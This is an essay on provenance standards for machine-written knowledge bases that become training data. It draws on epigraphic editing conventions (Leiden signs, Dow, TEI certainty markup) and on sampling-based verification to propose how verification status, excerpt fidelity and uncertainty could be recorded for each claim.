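# Provenance standards for AI-maintained knowledge bases that become training data

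## How a machine-written knowledge base becomes training data

An AI-maintained knowledge base is a collection of pages or facts that a language model writes, links and revises, while people check some of it or none. Some encyclopedias, research wikis and company handbooks now take this form. Some of the text used to train later models comes from such collections, so a mistake on a machine-written page can remain in a model after the page is gone. Provenance is the record of where a claim or text came from and what anyone has done to it since. A claim here is a single true-or-false statement that a person can check separately from the statements around it. A provenance standard would specify what a knowledge base must record about each claim before another model is trained on it.

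### Training, fine-tuning and retrieval

A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called weights, to compute which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next in a text. During pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens through the model, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. This procedure does not distinguish true sentences from false ones. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller, chosen set of text to give an already trained model a skill, a manner or a body of knowledge. When that text consists of plain documents, researchers usually call the process continued pretraining.

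A model can also use a page without being trained on it. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software splits documents into passages, finds those most similar to a user's question and places them in the model's context window, the text the model works from as it answers. The model's weights don't change. A user can open the passage behind the answer, and a correction to the page takes effect with the next question. After training, the content is spread across the weights with no link back to the page, and correcting the page doesn't change the model.

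### The LLM wiki

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI and former director of AI at Tesla, popularized a different arrangement. He described on X a personal research wiki of about 100 articles and 400,000 words, nearly all written by a language model (Karpathy, 2026). Two days later he published a fuller account, *LLM Wiki* (2026), a short text for readers to give to their own AI agents. In it, he criticizes ordinary retrieval because the model starts from scratch with every question and accumulates nothing.

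The pattern has three layers. The bottom layer is the raw sources, such as articles, papers and data files, which the model reads but never changes. The next is the wiki, a folder of summaries, topic pages and comparisons that only the model writes and maintains. The third is the schema, a rules file that sets the page format and the steps the model follows.

Karpathy names three operations. To ingest a source, the model reads it, writes a summary page, updates the index, revises related pages (one source may affect 10 to 15) and adds a line to a log. To answer a query, it searches the index, reads the relevant pages and writes an answer with citations. In the third operation, which Karpathy calls linting after the programmers' term for automatic code checks, the model periodically checks for contradictions between pages, claims that newer sources have made outdated, pages without links and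 gaps that a web search could fill.

Good answers go back into the wiki as new pages. These pages draw on other wiki pages, which are themselves summaries, so they are at least two steps removed from any raw source. The listed checks compare pages with one another and with newer material, but they don't compare a sentence with the passage it came from, so the same wrong date repeated on six pages will pass.

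How closely people review the result depends on their preference. Karpathy prefers to add sources one at a time and read the summaries, but allows for large batches with less supervision. *LLM Knowledge Bases* (Saravia, 2026) describes a similar collection of research papers, where paper selection began as manual review and is now fully automatic. The pattern has also spread beyond programmers. In *An LLM wiki changed how I work*, the journalist Casey Newton describes building a wiki for a reporting beat.

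Under "Further explorations" in the original post, Karpathy wrote that as a wiki grows, the natural next wish is to generate synthetic data from it (training text produced by a model) and fine-tune a model to "know" the material in its weights. A post on 4 April returned to the idea. Fine-tuning also has a practical motive, because a model uses many tokens to read a wiki. In *Single-Round Vector RAG vs an LLM-Compiled Wiki*, Cochran (2026) had one model answer 13 questions over 24 papers, both with a wiki and with plain retrieval. The wiki used about 21 times as many tokens per question. It was much better at connecting findings across papers, although a variant of retrieval closed most of that gap.

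The technology news site VentureBeat went further than Karpathy, arguing that continuous linting makes a wiki increasingly pure and so "the perfect training set". That does not follow, because linting of this kind makes pages agree with each other, and a model trained on them would learn the agreed version whether or not any source supports it.

### Routes into a later model

In Karpathy's route, the owner of a wiki deliberately picks pages, turns them into training text and fine-tunes a model on it. The owner has the raw sources, the log and the pages in one place and could check every claim before training.

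A developer can also have a model rewrite an encyclopedia into a much larger corpus, as the company Pleias did with Wikipedia articles for its SYNTH corpus. Rewording alone seems to achieve little. *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2025) reports that earlier researchers who trained Llama 2 models on paraphrased Wikipedia articles saw no consistent improvement.

Web crawling can bring a public wiki into training data without anyone making a decision about that wiki. Programs copy public pages in bulk, and developers filter the copies and train on what remains. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026 (95% credible interval 22.9–24.4%). The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year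 since. These figures cover pages before filtering, so the share in a training set may be quite different.

Crawlers can also collect machine-written reference works, such as Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that xAI's model Grok writes. A much smaller example is RegenTribes' *Karpathy LLM Wiki Pattern*, a page in a public bot-written wiki. It dates Karpathy's text to about 2022, four years too early, although it cites that text as its source and the text has its creation date at the top. The page has some provenance, but apparently nobody compared it with the source.

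### A small corpus rewritten into a large one

Yang and colleagues developed a detailed method, EntiGraph, for turning a small collection into effective training text. They tried to teach Llama 3 8B, a fairly small open model, the content of 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all. First, a stronger model, GPT-4, lists the entities in a document (people, things and concepts). Then, given the document and two or three of those entities, it writes a passage on how they relate within the document. Repeating this over many pairs and triplets produced 455 million tokens, or 350 for every source token. The team continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on this text, with some ordinary text mixed in, and tested it on 4,609 four-choice questions about the documents.

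| Set-up | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original model, no documents at hand | 39.49% |
| After training on the raw texts | 38.15% |
| After training on the EntiGraph text | 56.22% |
| Original model with retrieval | 60.35% |
| EntiGraph-trained model with retrieval | 62.60% |

Training the model on a machine's rewriting of the source texts gave about 80% of the gain that retrieval gives, while training on the originals gave no measurable gain. Plain paraphrase improved accuracy much more slowly, which *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) attributes to a lack of diversity. When Yang and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with a much weaker writer, accuracy started lower but rose at the same rate, so the gain does not seem to come merely from GPT-4's own knowledge. This finding is awkward for provenance because the text that trained the model well differed greatly from the sources' wording.

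A simple mathematical model in the same paper explains why rewriting helps when it adds no facts. Picture knowledge as a table of entity pairs, with a 1 wherever the language model has memorised the relation between two entities. The source supplies each relation with a small probability *p*. At every step the rewriter draws a random pair (*x*, *y*) and looks for a chain of relations in the source that leads from *x* to *y*. If it finds one, it writes out how *x* relates to *y* and to every entity along the way. After *t* steps the expected share of filled cells is roughly

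Acc(*t*) ≈ *p* + *C* · (1 − Σₖ μ(*k*) · (1 − *a*ₖ)ᵗ)

Here *C* depends on how many pairs the source connects by some chain, and μ(*k*) is the proportion of pairs that fill in at rate *a*ₖ. The curve rises linearly at first, then logarithmically with the amount of text, and finally flattens, because rewriting cannot connect pairs that no chain in the source connects. The model assumes that every relation in the source is true. If one is false, the same mechanism spreads the error, because every chain that runs through that relation produces another unsupported statement.

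Yang and colleagues checked for invented claims by labelling 150 random sentences from the synthetic corpus by hand. They judged about half to be subjective and found almost all of the factual ones correct. But about 75 sentences are too few to tell an error rate of 1% from one of 3%. They also warn that the rewriting model could invent more when given harder material, such as the research papers that many of these wikis hold.

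### One claim round the loop

An invented example shows where errors enter. In a 1931 report, an engineer writes that the Corvane Bridge "probably carried its first traffic in the autumn of 1884" and adds that the toll book for that year has not survived. A model ingests a scan of the report.

Errors can first enter when the model reads the source. It may misread 1884 as 1834, or miss the remark about the toll book. *EvoWiki* (Chen, Wang and Que, 2026) traced 212 errors made by a system that builds a wiki from meeting records and similar text. In 27.4% of them, the model had left the needed fact out of the wiki, and in 11.8% it had distorted the fact while extracting it. The system stores the source meeting and passage with every fact. A pointer to the source evidently does not prevent misreading, but it lets someone discover it.

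In the next step, summarising, the model writes "The Corvane Bridge opened in autumn 1884." The date is right, but the summary omits "probably" and the missing toll book, and it turns first traffic into an opening. Cochran had two people judge a sample of 100 cited claims from across the systems' answers in the comparison above. They found support for 78% or 86% of the wiki's claims, depending on the annotator, against 78% for retrieval. These figures give only a rough idea of the loss, because the sample was small and some of the failures may have arisen in answering rather than in compiling the wiki.

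Then the model merges pages. A tourist leaflet also gives 1884, a date copied from the engineer, so the merged page cites two sources that seem to agree but aren't independent. When sources conflict, Nous Research's *Llm Wiki*, a working rules file for its Hermes agent, instructs the agent to check dates first, on the grounds that newer sources generally supersede older ones, and to note both positions if the contradiction is genuine. The preference for newer sources suits project decisions better than history. Failure to replace an old state with a new one caused 15.1% of the errors that Chen and colleagues traced, and when they switched off the labels that distinguish current facts from superseded ones, average accuracy fell from 60.09% to 51.46%. *Retrieval as Reasoning* (2026), which describes another wiki-building system, lists unsupported facts, malformed references and contradictions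 between pages among the faults of model-written wikis. In a comment under Karpathy's text, one reader had already asked how to stop hallucinations from slowly becoming "ground truth" over many updates.

Training is the fourth point. A rewriting step like EntiGraph's could turn the one sentence about the bridge into hundreds, including deductions such as "Corvane's first toll-keeper took up the post in 1884", which no document supports. The new model learns the date without the citation. It may also learn the date badly or damage its knowledge of other facts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) reports that training a model on one updated fact turned correct answers about connected facts into wrong ones, with measurable effects up to five links away. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model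 on facts that had changed in Wikipedia neither taught it those facts nor harmed its knowledge of stable ones. The two results, which come from different tests, disagree about damage to other facts, but neither gives much reason to think that a later correction to the bridge page would reliably update a model that had already learned the old version.

The loop is complete when someone asks the new model about the bridge, gets "1884" with no caveat, and adds the answer to another wiki or publishes it. A crawler collects the answer, and the next knowledge base then has what looks like a new source for the date, without the engineer's doubt.

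### What a record has to capture

Three things about each claim would let a person, or a filter ahead of training, notice what happened to the bridge:

- Verification status: whether anyone checked the claim, who did so, against what, when and with what result. The "who" matters. Cochran's automatic scorer agreed with the human annotators on only 50 to 54 of 100 claims at first, and on 65 to 69 after the correction of an error that had cut off part of the evidence.
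- Excerpt fidelity: how exactly a quotation or paraphrase keeps the words and meaning of its source. "Opened" for "carried its first traffic" is a small loss that a bare link to the report would hide.
- Uncertainty: how doubtful the claim is, and whose doubt it is. The engineer's "probably" differs from a model's trouble with a smudged digit, and both differ from a conflict between two sources.

Current practice covers these unevenly. The Nous Research file requires a digital fingerprint of each raw source, so that later changes can be detected, and calls for source markers at the ends of paragraphs on pages that draw on three or more sources. The markers name a file but not a passage within it. A confidence grade is optional and applies to a whole page, and no field records who checked a claim against its source. Under these rules, the bridge page could state the opening date without "probably"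 and, with the leaflet counted as a second source, be graded "high".

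## How editors mark doubtful and supplied text

On a bridge page written under those rules, a reader could not tell the engineer's words from a model's reworking of them. Scholars who publish damaged inscriptions and papyri have a similar problem. They print letters they can see beside letters they have supplied, and most of their readers will never see the original. Since the 1930s they have used a common set of signs to distinguish the two. Their experience shows which signs lasted and how signs failed, but it is not a controlled test and includes only the failures that somebody noticed.

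### The Leiden conventions

In 1931 papyrologists at a congress in Leiden agreed on a single set of signs for their editions. The Union Académique Internationale, an association of academies, published a version for all Greek and Latin texts the next year. Over the following decade and a half the signs spread widely among editors of inscriptions and papyri, though editors of literary authors kept their own habits. The main ones are these:

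| Sign | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [abc] | Lost letters that the editor supplies |
| [...] | Lost letters that the editor does not supply, one dot for each |
| [---] | A gap of uncertain length |
| ẹ | Traces that could belong to more than one letter |
| ⟦abc⟧ | Letters that someone deliberately erased |
| <abc> | Letters that the editor adds or substitutes to correct the carver |
| {abc} | Letters that the carver cut by mistake and the editor deletes |
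| a(bc) | An abbreviation that the editor completes |

An invented line shows them together. A stone tablet from a bridge has lost its left edge and one corner, and an editor prints:

> [This bri]dge was opẹned by ⟦J. Hale⟧, may(or), in 188[.]

The editor has supplied "This bri". Only the upright and the two upper bars of the first *e* in "opened" survive, so the letter could be an E or an F. Somebody chiselled out J. Hale's name, but it is still legible. The carver cut only MAY, and the editor completed the word. The last digit is missing, and the editor does not guess it. A reader can work out what is physically on the stone by ignoring everything the editor contributed.

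Readers need these marks because so much text is missing. Excluding the small columns that mark graves, less than half of the average Greek inscription survives, according to Sterling Dow's *Conventions in Editing* (1969). Dow, a Harvard archaeologist, wrote it to clarify the Leiden system, which editors had used for nearly forty years.

Some of the clarifications also apply to knowledge bases. One is that a gap needs a label that others can cite. In a long Athenian list of contributors, Johannes Kirchner left four lines unnumbered because nothing in them was legible, although he believed they had once existed. Anyone who later read a letter there, or wanted to count the missing donors, had no line number to cite. Dow would number every area that may have held writing. By the same reasoning, the lost toll book of the Corvane Bridge should have its own entry, so that later pages can refer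 to the gap in the evidence.

Another useful convention is underlining letters that an earlier editor read but that have since broken off the stone. EpiDoc, a set of guidelines for encoding inscriptions and papyri, still lists such letters as a separate category. A web page that someone checked last year but that has since disappeared is a similar case.

For most of the century before Leiden, editors of Greek inscriptions used angle brackets for letters that the reader should delete. After about 1932, they usually used them for letters that the editor had added. A reader who applies the modern key to an edition from 1900 will therefore mistake deletions for additions. A knowledge base that changes the meaning of "verified" or "high confidence" will mislead readers in the same way unless each record states which version of the rules it follows.

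### Reading a letter in isolation

Editors put a dot under a doubtful letter, but they disagreed about what should count as doubt. Under Dow's strict rule, an editor ignores the context and dots any letter that the surviving strokes would not identify in isolation. In the invented line, the word with a damaged letter between "op" and "ned" can hardly be anything but "opened". The letter still gets a dot, because its strokes alone would also fit an F.

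An editor dots a damaged letter only if what survives could belong to a different letter. If only the left upright of a Greek pi (Π) survives, the editor dots it, since other letters have such an upright. If the upper right corner survives, the editor prints the letter plain, however worn the rest is, because that corner is enough to identify it.

The rule exists because an editor who lets context settle a reading brings in their own opinions and decides for the reader which contexts are decisive. Dow wanted the printed text to give "a true impression of the reading of each letter in isolation". The dots show a later scholar with a different idea of the sentence which letters are open to another reading. Without them, letters the first editor had settled from context would look like independent evidence for that editor's idea of the sentence.

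A smudge in the engineer's report might leave the year readable as either 1834 or 1884. The wiki already has the tourist leaflet, which gives 1884. A model that reads the scan with the leaflet's page in its context window will probably write 1884 for the report too. The wiki then has two sources that agree, although the leaflet determined how the model read the report. Under an equivalent of the dot rule, the model would first copy the passage with no other source in its context window, and mark the smudged digit. It would then enter "1884" separately as a conclusion and name the leaflet as the reason.

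This is harder for a language model than for an epigrapher, because a language model works by predicting text from its context. Removing the other pages from the context window helps, but the model may have seen the document, or the leaflet's date, in training. *Stoicheia* (2026) addresses this problem in a model for restoring ancient Greek texts. Its developers trained eleven versions on different selections of text, so that for any passage at least one version has never read it. An editor can choose that version and know that it isn't recalling a published restoration.

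Some editors also use the dot more loosely. The University of Waterloo's handout *Greek Epigraphy* puts it under letters whose reading "is not absolutely certain", which would let an editor omit it once the context seemed clear. An edition in the Center for Hellenic Studies' *Text and Translation* uses dots for uncertain letters in most of an inscription, but in a part of the stone that is now lost they mark departures from the first printed edition. EpiDoc's *Ambiguous Characters (Leiden underdotted)* (2025) keeps the strict definition, in which the dot marks traces that do not identify the letter outside its context. It uses the dot only for the physical state of the characters and a different mark for doubt about what a word or name means. A knowledge base also needs separate marks for doubtful text and doubtful meaning, because the legibility of a sentence does not determine whether its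 meaning is clear.

### How much an editor may supply

Everyone agreed that square brackets should mark restorations, but they disputed what editors could put inside them. The dispute depended on who should have to judge a conjecture.

Kirchner generally printed only restorations he considered certain and put less secure ones in the commentary, so readers could take a bracketed word as his firm claim about what stood on the stone. Dow saw two weaknesses in this policy. If readers trust every bracket, a less scrupulous editor can make a favourite conjecture look certain by bracketing it. And when a text has many probable restorations, the commentary becomes a second text, which students end up pencilling into the first.

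Benjamin Meritt, in a 1940 book, and Malcolm McGregor, in a review of it, defended much greater freedom for editors. An editor could print a restoration that fitted the space and gave a possible sense, even without claiming to have the exact words. Their case has some force, because a continuous text is easier to follow and criticise than fragments with notes, and a wrong suggestion may prompt somebody to find a better one. Meritt held that the brackets protect the reader, since they show exactly what survives. McGregor conceded that epigraphers needed a way to distinguish established restorations from tentative ones, but hesitated to add yet another sign.

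Dow objected that brackets show which letters the editor supplied but not how certain they are, so every reader has to repeat the editor's research. In Dow's example, the letters "Erkh-" on an Athenian juror's ticket might have begun a personal name, and an index listed "Erkhimenes". But that name came from a different inscription, where an editor had supplied its first letters. After a long search through reference works, Dow found no sign that the name existed. An impression taken from that other inscription then showed that an earlier editor had also misread the surviving letters. Few readers could have done that work. Some stop trusting restorations, and one historian said of a heavily restored edition that he accepted "only what is on the stone", thereby rejecting the secure restorations along with the guesses.

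Whether a restoration is clerical or supplies facts matters more than which general policy an editor follows. Clerical restorations complete a regular spelling or a formula that occurs in the same place in many similar documents, and a mistake in one has little effect. Other restorations supply facts. Meritt and his co-editors filled in eighteen lines of an Athenian tribute list for 443/2 BC, with cities and sums, where no letter or numeral survives. They worked from the lists of other years, and the cities probably did pay. But a drought, an epidemic or local unrest could have changed any of the amounts, and the editors were in effect asserting payments by thousands of people. A model that expands "the Br." to "the Bridge" is making a clerical restoration. It is supplying facts when it fills in a missing opening date from the dates of neighbouring bridges, or deduces when the first toll-keeper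 started.

Dow's solution was a small raised question mark inside the brackets for a restoration that is probable but not certain. Kirchner and others had used one occasionally. The proposed rules give an editor four options:

- Brackets alone, where no reasonable doubt remains, as with a formula that occurs often in the same place in the same class of documents.
- Brackets with a question mark, where a restoration is definitely probable but lacks enough independent support.
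- A heading that labels the whole text a conjectural restoration, where question marks would otherwise cover the page.
- The commentary only, for suggestions that give the general sense or do not fit the space.

These grades depend largely on the kind of evidence behind a restoration, which others can look up, and less on the editor's confidence. Dow expected editors to complain about ugly pages and to be tempted to give themselves the benefit of the doubt. But when editors must choose whether to add a question mark, their choice is on record and others can criticise it.

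Editors now ordinarily mark doubtful restorations with a question mark. *Editorial restoration* (Tupman 2026), part of the EpiDoc guidelines, gives the example Bon[ifatius?] and records the doubt as a "low" certainty value on the supplied letters. EpiDoc also allows restorations of the kind Meritt wanted, which give only the probable sense, provided editors label them with "e.g." inside the brackets.

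### Two conjectures that passed for fact

In 1909 the German scholar J. Oehler wrote an entry on the officials called *epimeletai*, or supervisors, for the Pauly-Wissowa encyclopedia of classical antiquity. He quoted two Athenian inscriptions as reading *hairethentes epimeletai dikasterion*, "elected supervisors of the courts". As Dow points out, only the last letter of *hairethentes*, "elected", was on the stone. An earlier editor, R. Neubauer, had supplied the rest, and Oehler left out the brackets marking it as supplied. He also cited Wilhelm Dittenberger in support of the restoration, although Dittenberger had explicitly rejected it. The space probably held the name of a magistrate's home district instead.

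The supervisors probably were elected, though there is no specific evidence of this. A reader who checked only whether the statement was plausible would therefore have missed the error. The quotation presented a reasonable guess as documentary evidence, and an encyclopedia then repeated it to people who had little reason to check the inscriptions. Comparing the quotation with the cited edition would have exposed both faults, the lost editorial mark and the misreported authority.

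Dow wanted every square bracket in a formal text to be paired, so that a quotation that starts or stops inside a restoration still marks the text as restored. Retrieval software can lose this marking when it splits a document into passages, because it may cut between an opening bracket and its closing one. A mark on each claim would survive the cut better than a pair of brackets around a long stretch of text.

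In the second case the brackets stayed where they were. Athens republished Draco's law on homicide on stone in the late fifth century BC, and most of the surviving text is badly damaged. In 1867 Ulrich Köhler restored the end of line 33 so that it referred to someone "starting unjust blows", and took this as a sign of a rule on self-defence. Harris (2016), in *The Nature of Self-Defense in Draco's Homicide Law*, traces what happened next:

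- Köhler gave no argument or evidence for the restoration.
- In 1898 Engelbert Drerup objected that the passage behind it, from a speech attributed to the orator Antiphon, only blames a dead man for starting a fight. It does not say that his opponent had a right to kill him.
- In 1968 Ronald Stroud accepted the restoration, apparently unaware of Drerup's objection, and reported new letters that seemed to confirm it.
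- Michael Gagarin adopted Stroud's text. In 1978 he wrote that a provision on killing in self-defence "apparently occupied lines 33–36", and he repeated the view in a book three years later.

In November 2016 Robert Pitt examined the stone again, using photographs that combine light from many angles. At the join of lines 33 and 34, where Stroud's text has "blows", Pitt could read only four letters with certainty. Further along, the letters of *adikon*, "unjust", are fairly clear, but without the surrounding words nobody can say what was unjust. Harris adds that in the other speeches where the phrase occurs, it belongs to the law of assault, where a court had to decide which of two brawlers struck first. On this view, the defendant in the Antiphon speech is stretching the assault law to cover a killing.

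Other historians may dispute that account of Athenian law. The re-reading of the stone is stronger evidence, although the scholars who did it are preparing a rival edition together. It shows that the restoration has very little support, but it doesn't show that the clause never existed.

For a century and a half, editors had marked Köhler's words as restored, and Gagarin even wrote "apparently". But the brackets could not show that Köhler had offered no argument or that Drerup had answered him. Stroud's new letters also show why the dot rule matters. Someone who expects a phrase can find strokes that fit it, and those strokes then appear to confirm it.

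In *Alexander and Philippi* (1993), the historian Ernst Badian described a similar circular argument, which he called, as he had before, "history from square brackets". A fragmentary inscription from Philippi mentions an embassy to Alexander the Great. N. G. L. Hammond filled a gap before Alexander's name with the word "king" and called the restoration "almost certain". He then used it as evidence that official texts gave Macedonian kings that title early in Alexander's reign. Badian objected that nothing outside the brackets supported this theory, though he did not call it false. He suggested other ways to fill the gap without claiming certainty for any of them. A wiki can produce the same circular argument faster when a model fills a gap with what its training makes likely and a later page cites the filled gap as evidence for the general pattern.

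### Marks in the text and notes beside it

Oehler's mistake shows the need for a mark that stays attached to the words. In the Draco case, a reader needed a note on who had proposed the restoration, on what grounds, and who disagreed. Editors have long used both marks and notes. The notes make up the critical apparatus, which records variant readings and the editor's changes, while longer arguments go in a commentary.

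Editors would still need notes even if they had more signs. Dow rejected proposals for extra brackets and for a double question mark for restorations that are merely possible, arguing that a larger set of signs burdens everyone and still doesn't guarantee that readers understand it. For the rarer corrections, the notes should simply state the facts. But people quote the text without the notes, so the practical compromise is a few marks that anyone can learn, each with a link to a fuller note.

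Preparing text for machine training can remove editors' marks. *Restoring ancient text using deep learning* (2019) presented Pythia, a model that proposes missing letters in Greek inscriptions. The team deleted the Leiden symbols around letters in its training data. Without the brackets, an editor's conjecture looks the same as an inscribed word, and the model learns from both in the same way. Later work has paid more attention to this distinction, and *Stoicheia* made "separable editorial layers" one of its four requirements. Storing the layers separately at least lets developers choose whether to include the marks in training text, but experiments are needed to show whether a language model learns anything from confidence marks.

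### Certainty and responsibility in TEI

The Text Encoding Initiative (TEI) maintains the most widely used guidelines for scholarly texts in digital form. An encoder puts labels, called tags, around pieces of text, for instance to identify a word as a place name. EpiDoc applies TEI to ancient documents. It treats the Leiden distinctions as an adequate basis, but it records what each sign means and leaves the printed form to software. If the emperor Trajan's name in a Latin inscription is printed as Ṭ[rai]ani, the file tags "T" as unclear and "rai" as lost and supplied by the editor, and leaves "ani" untagged.

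TEI's *Certainty, Precision, and Responsibility* describes ways to record doubt in more detail than brackets and dots allow. The simplest is a signed note in ordinary prose, which can explain anything but can't be sorted or counted by software. The structured alternative uses separate fields. One identifies the piece of text, and another, called *locus*, names the aspect in doubt, such as whether a word is a place name, where the name begins or whether the transcription is right. A third, *degree*, gives the level of confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and further fields can hold an alternative reading or a condition.

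TEI also lets editors record who is responsible for each decision. In one of its examples, one person is responsible for transcribing a barely legible word and another for deciding that it is a proper name. Most wikis cannot record responsibility this precisely. A page may name the model that wrote it, but a different model may have read the scan, another may have merged two pages, and a person may have approved the result. Any of them could have introduced an error.

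TEI also distinguishes certainty from precision. An editor may be certain of "about 1884" but doubt the more precise "4 October 1884". A single confidence score per page, like the one in the Nous Research rules, merges the two.

TEI lets an encoder make one doubt conditional on another. In "Elizabeth went to Essex. She had always liked Essex", the name could mean the county or the Earl of Essex, and an encoder might give the county a probability of 0.6. If software treated the two mentions as independent, it would give a probability of 0.48 to their having different meanings. The encoder can prevent this by stating that if the first Essex is the county, the second certainly is too.

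Copied sources have the same structure. Suppose the engineer's date for the bridge has an 80% chance of being right, and the leaflet copied it faithfully. Software that treated the two sources as independent, each with an 80% chance of being right, would calculate a 4% chance that both are wrong. The actual chance is 20%, because the leaflet is wrong whenever the engineer is.

TEI's fullest example is the sentence "Ernest went to old Saybrook". The encoder thinks there is a 60% chance that Saybrook is a person and a 40% chance that it is a place. If it is a person, the name is probably just "Saybrook" (90%). If it is a place, "Saybrook" and "old Saybrook" are equally likely. Multiplying along each branch gives:

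| Reading | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| "Saybrook", a person | 0.6 × 0.9 | 0.54 |
| "Saybrook", a place | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| "old Saybrook", a place | 0.4 × 0.5 | 0.20 |
| A person, but the name begins elsewhere | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |

The chapter's explanation wrongly says that the encoding gives no alternative for the last 0.06. One of the six certainty statements puts the other possible starting point just before "old", which makes "old Saybrook" a person's name or nickname. The mismatch appears in both the August 2025 and the July 2026 versions. This small error in the official explanation of a five-word sentence suggests how easily hand-written conditional probabilities go wrong.

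### Whether numerical degrees are worth recording

Critics can object that such numbers are subjective and that hardly anyone uses them. The evidence supports the second objection. In *Analyzing and Visualizing Uncertain Knowledge*, Kozak, Rodríguez and colleagues describe a platform built to make TEI's certainty markup easier, and they report that real projects rarely use the markup. They expect that most scholars will want to mark a reading as uncertain without adding more detail. When they tried the platform with users, people disagreed even about the names of the categories. Some preferred "imprecision" and others "vagueness" for the same thing.

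TEI calls the degree a probability "assessed in some subjective way", and the degrees in its examples don't always follow the rules of probability. Two rival expansions of the abbreviation SGML, one of them a joke, have degrees of 0.9 and 0.5, which should add up to no more than 1 if only one expansion can be right.

Kozak and colleagues nevertheless keep degrees of certainty. People choose between words such as "high", "medium", "low" and "unknown", since nobody can feel the difference between 0.67 and 0.68, while algorithms may enter numbers. Their main argument is that when two scholars edit the same text without talking to each other, even a rough grade shows a colleague where to look first. That seems right, and it applies even more to a wiki whose next editor is a model with no memory of the previous session. But this is an argument that grades are useful, and the paper does not test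 whether readings that users graded "high" were correct more often.

Subjectivity alone is a weak objection, because "probably" is subjective too. It matters more whether anyone can check how accurate the judgments are. An epigrapher may make a few dozen doubtful restorations and wait decades for a new fragment to test them against. Dow once restored fourteen lines of an Athenian decree to work out the height of the slab, and years passed before joining fragments showed that his text was two lines too long. A knowledge base may hold thousands of scores from the same model, and the sources are still available. Its owner can sample claims scored 0.9, compare each with its source and see whether about nine in ten are supported. If only seven in ten are, the owner can correct the scale. This check is possible only if each score is recorded with the name and version of the model that assigned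 it.

Some inscriptions survive only in transcriptions, which earlier scholars usually made some decades ago. Dow asked editors of these inscriptions to print the copy close to the new edition and to report how accurate the copyist was in general, which letters misled him, and how often. These error rates are better evidence about a doubtful letter than the copyist's own confidence. For a model that reads scans, the corresponding error rate is how often it confuses a 3 with an 8.

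When people grade claims by hand, categories tied to evidence seem better than decimals. The categories can be "stated outright in the source", "implied by the source", and "supplied by an editor by analogy". A second person can apply the same test and may reach a different answer, which is one reason editors and archives have others check their work.

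## How editors and archives verify a copy

Editors verify a copy by comparing it with the original, word by word. Archives hold far too many documents for their staff to do this, so archivists judge a document mainly by who made it, who has kept it and what they did to it. A large machine-written wiki needs both methods, because its owner can rarely compare every claim with its source, and a page with perfect custody can still be wrong because the model misread the source.

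### An inspector's questions

American literary editors have had a formal seal of accuracy since 1967. According to *A Guide to Documentary Editing*, a centre set up by the Modern Language Association (MLA) published its editorial principles that year and began awarding the seal to volumes that met its standards. The MLA's committee on editions also wrote a checklist for inspectors, or vettors, called *Guiding Questions for Vettors of Print and Electronic Editions*. The vettor answers each question with yes, no or not applicable and adds comments in a report.

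The inspector must check whether the editor compared every transcription in full with the original document. Comparison with a photocopy doesn't count, presumably because a photocopy can lose a pencilled correction or make a stain look like a comma. For the bridge page, the original is the engineer's report or, if that isn't available, the scan. If the model misread 1884 as 1834 when it extracted text from the scan, someone who checks the page against that text will find 1834 in both places and approve the mistake.

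An editor who has not compared everything can still pass review by saying so in the edition. A knowledge base could follow this rule by giving every claim an explicit status, including "unchecked". An empty status field is worse than "unchecked" because it could mean either that nobody checked the claim or that somebody did and forgot to record it.

Someone other than the original transcriber must also have checked each transcription completely, though they may use a photocopy. A second reader is needed because the first is likely to misread the same stroke in the same way again. This is also a reason to doubt a model's check of its own work in a new session, since the weights are the same. A model from another developer is probably a better second reader, though the two models may have trained on much of the same text and share some habits. The checklist also covers collation, the comparison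 of two or more texts to record their differences, and the inspector finds out how many times different people repeated the collation.

Inspectors themselves sample the transcriptions, the collations and the editor's list of changes, and put the results in the report. They also spot-check the quotations and references in the introduction, the textual essay and the text, where a mistake like Oehler's would appear. The introduction can misquote the main text even when that text is perfect, just as a wiki's summary page can misreport a source that the wiki stores faithfully.

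Corrections need checking too. When a printer resets a line to fix a comma, a word may drop out of the next line, so the inspector asks how the editor checks the rest of the text at each new stage of proof. The first correct proof also needs comparing with the final output. A language model can do the same damage on a larger scale, because if the owner tells it to correct the bridge's date, it may rewrite the whole paragraph and lose the word "probably" again. Software can list every sentence that changed between two versions, and the claims in those sentences should then go back to "unchecked", whatever their previous status.

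After publication, the editor should keep a public, up-to-date correction file. This matters even more when the readers are developers who copy a wiki for training. A developer who copied the wiki in March can check the file in June and remove the claims that turned out to be wrong before training the next model. It would be enough for each entry to give the old wording, the new wording, the date and the reason.

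The checklist sets no sample size or acceptable error rate, so the inspector must decide whether the results are good enough. The Modern Language Association's *Guidelines for Editors of Scholarly Editions* are equally general, listing accuracy, adequacy, appropriateness, consistency and explicitness as their principles. That may work for a specialist who spends weeks with one edition, but the owner of a wiki in which a single new source can change 15 pages needs to know how much a sample of a given size can prove.

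### What a clean sample can prove

If a share *p* of the claims in a knowledge base is wrong and an inspector draws *n* claims at random, the chance that all of them are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and a sample of 300, this chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An inspector who finds no errors in 300 random claims can therefore put the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would give an error-free sample less than one time in twenty.

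As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a clean sample is 3 divided by the sample size. A clean sample of 75 puts the rate below about 4%, and getting down to 0.1% takes about 3,000 claims. The limit rises if the inspector finds mistakes:

| Wrong claims among 300 | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.1% |
| 3 | 2.6% |

These figures hardly depend on the size of the knowledge base, so sampling is attractive for large ones. But a 1% error rate in 100,000 claims would still mean 1,000 wrong claims, and the sample doesn't show which ones they are. The 99,700 claims outside the sample remain unverified. Their records can show at most that nobody checked them individually and that they belong to a batch in which 300 random checks found no error.

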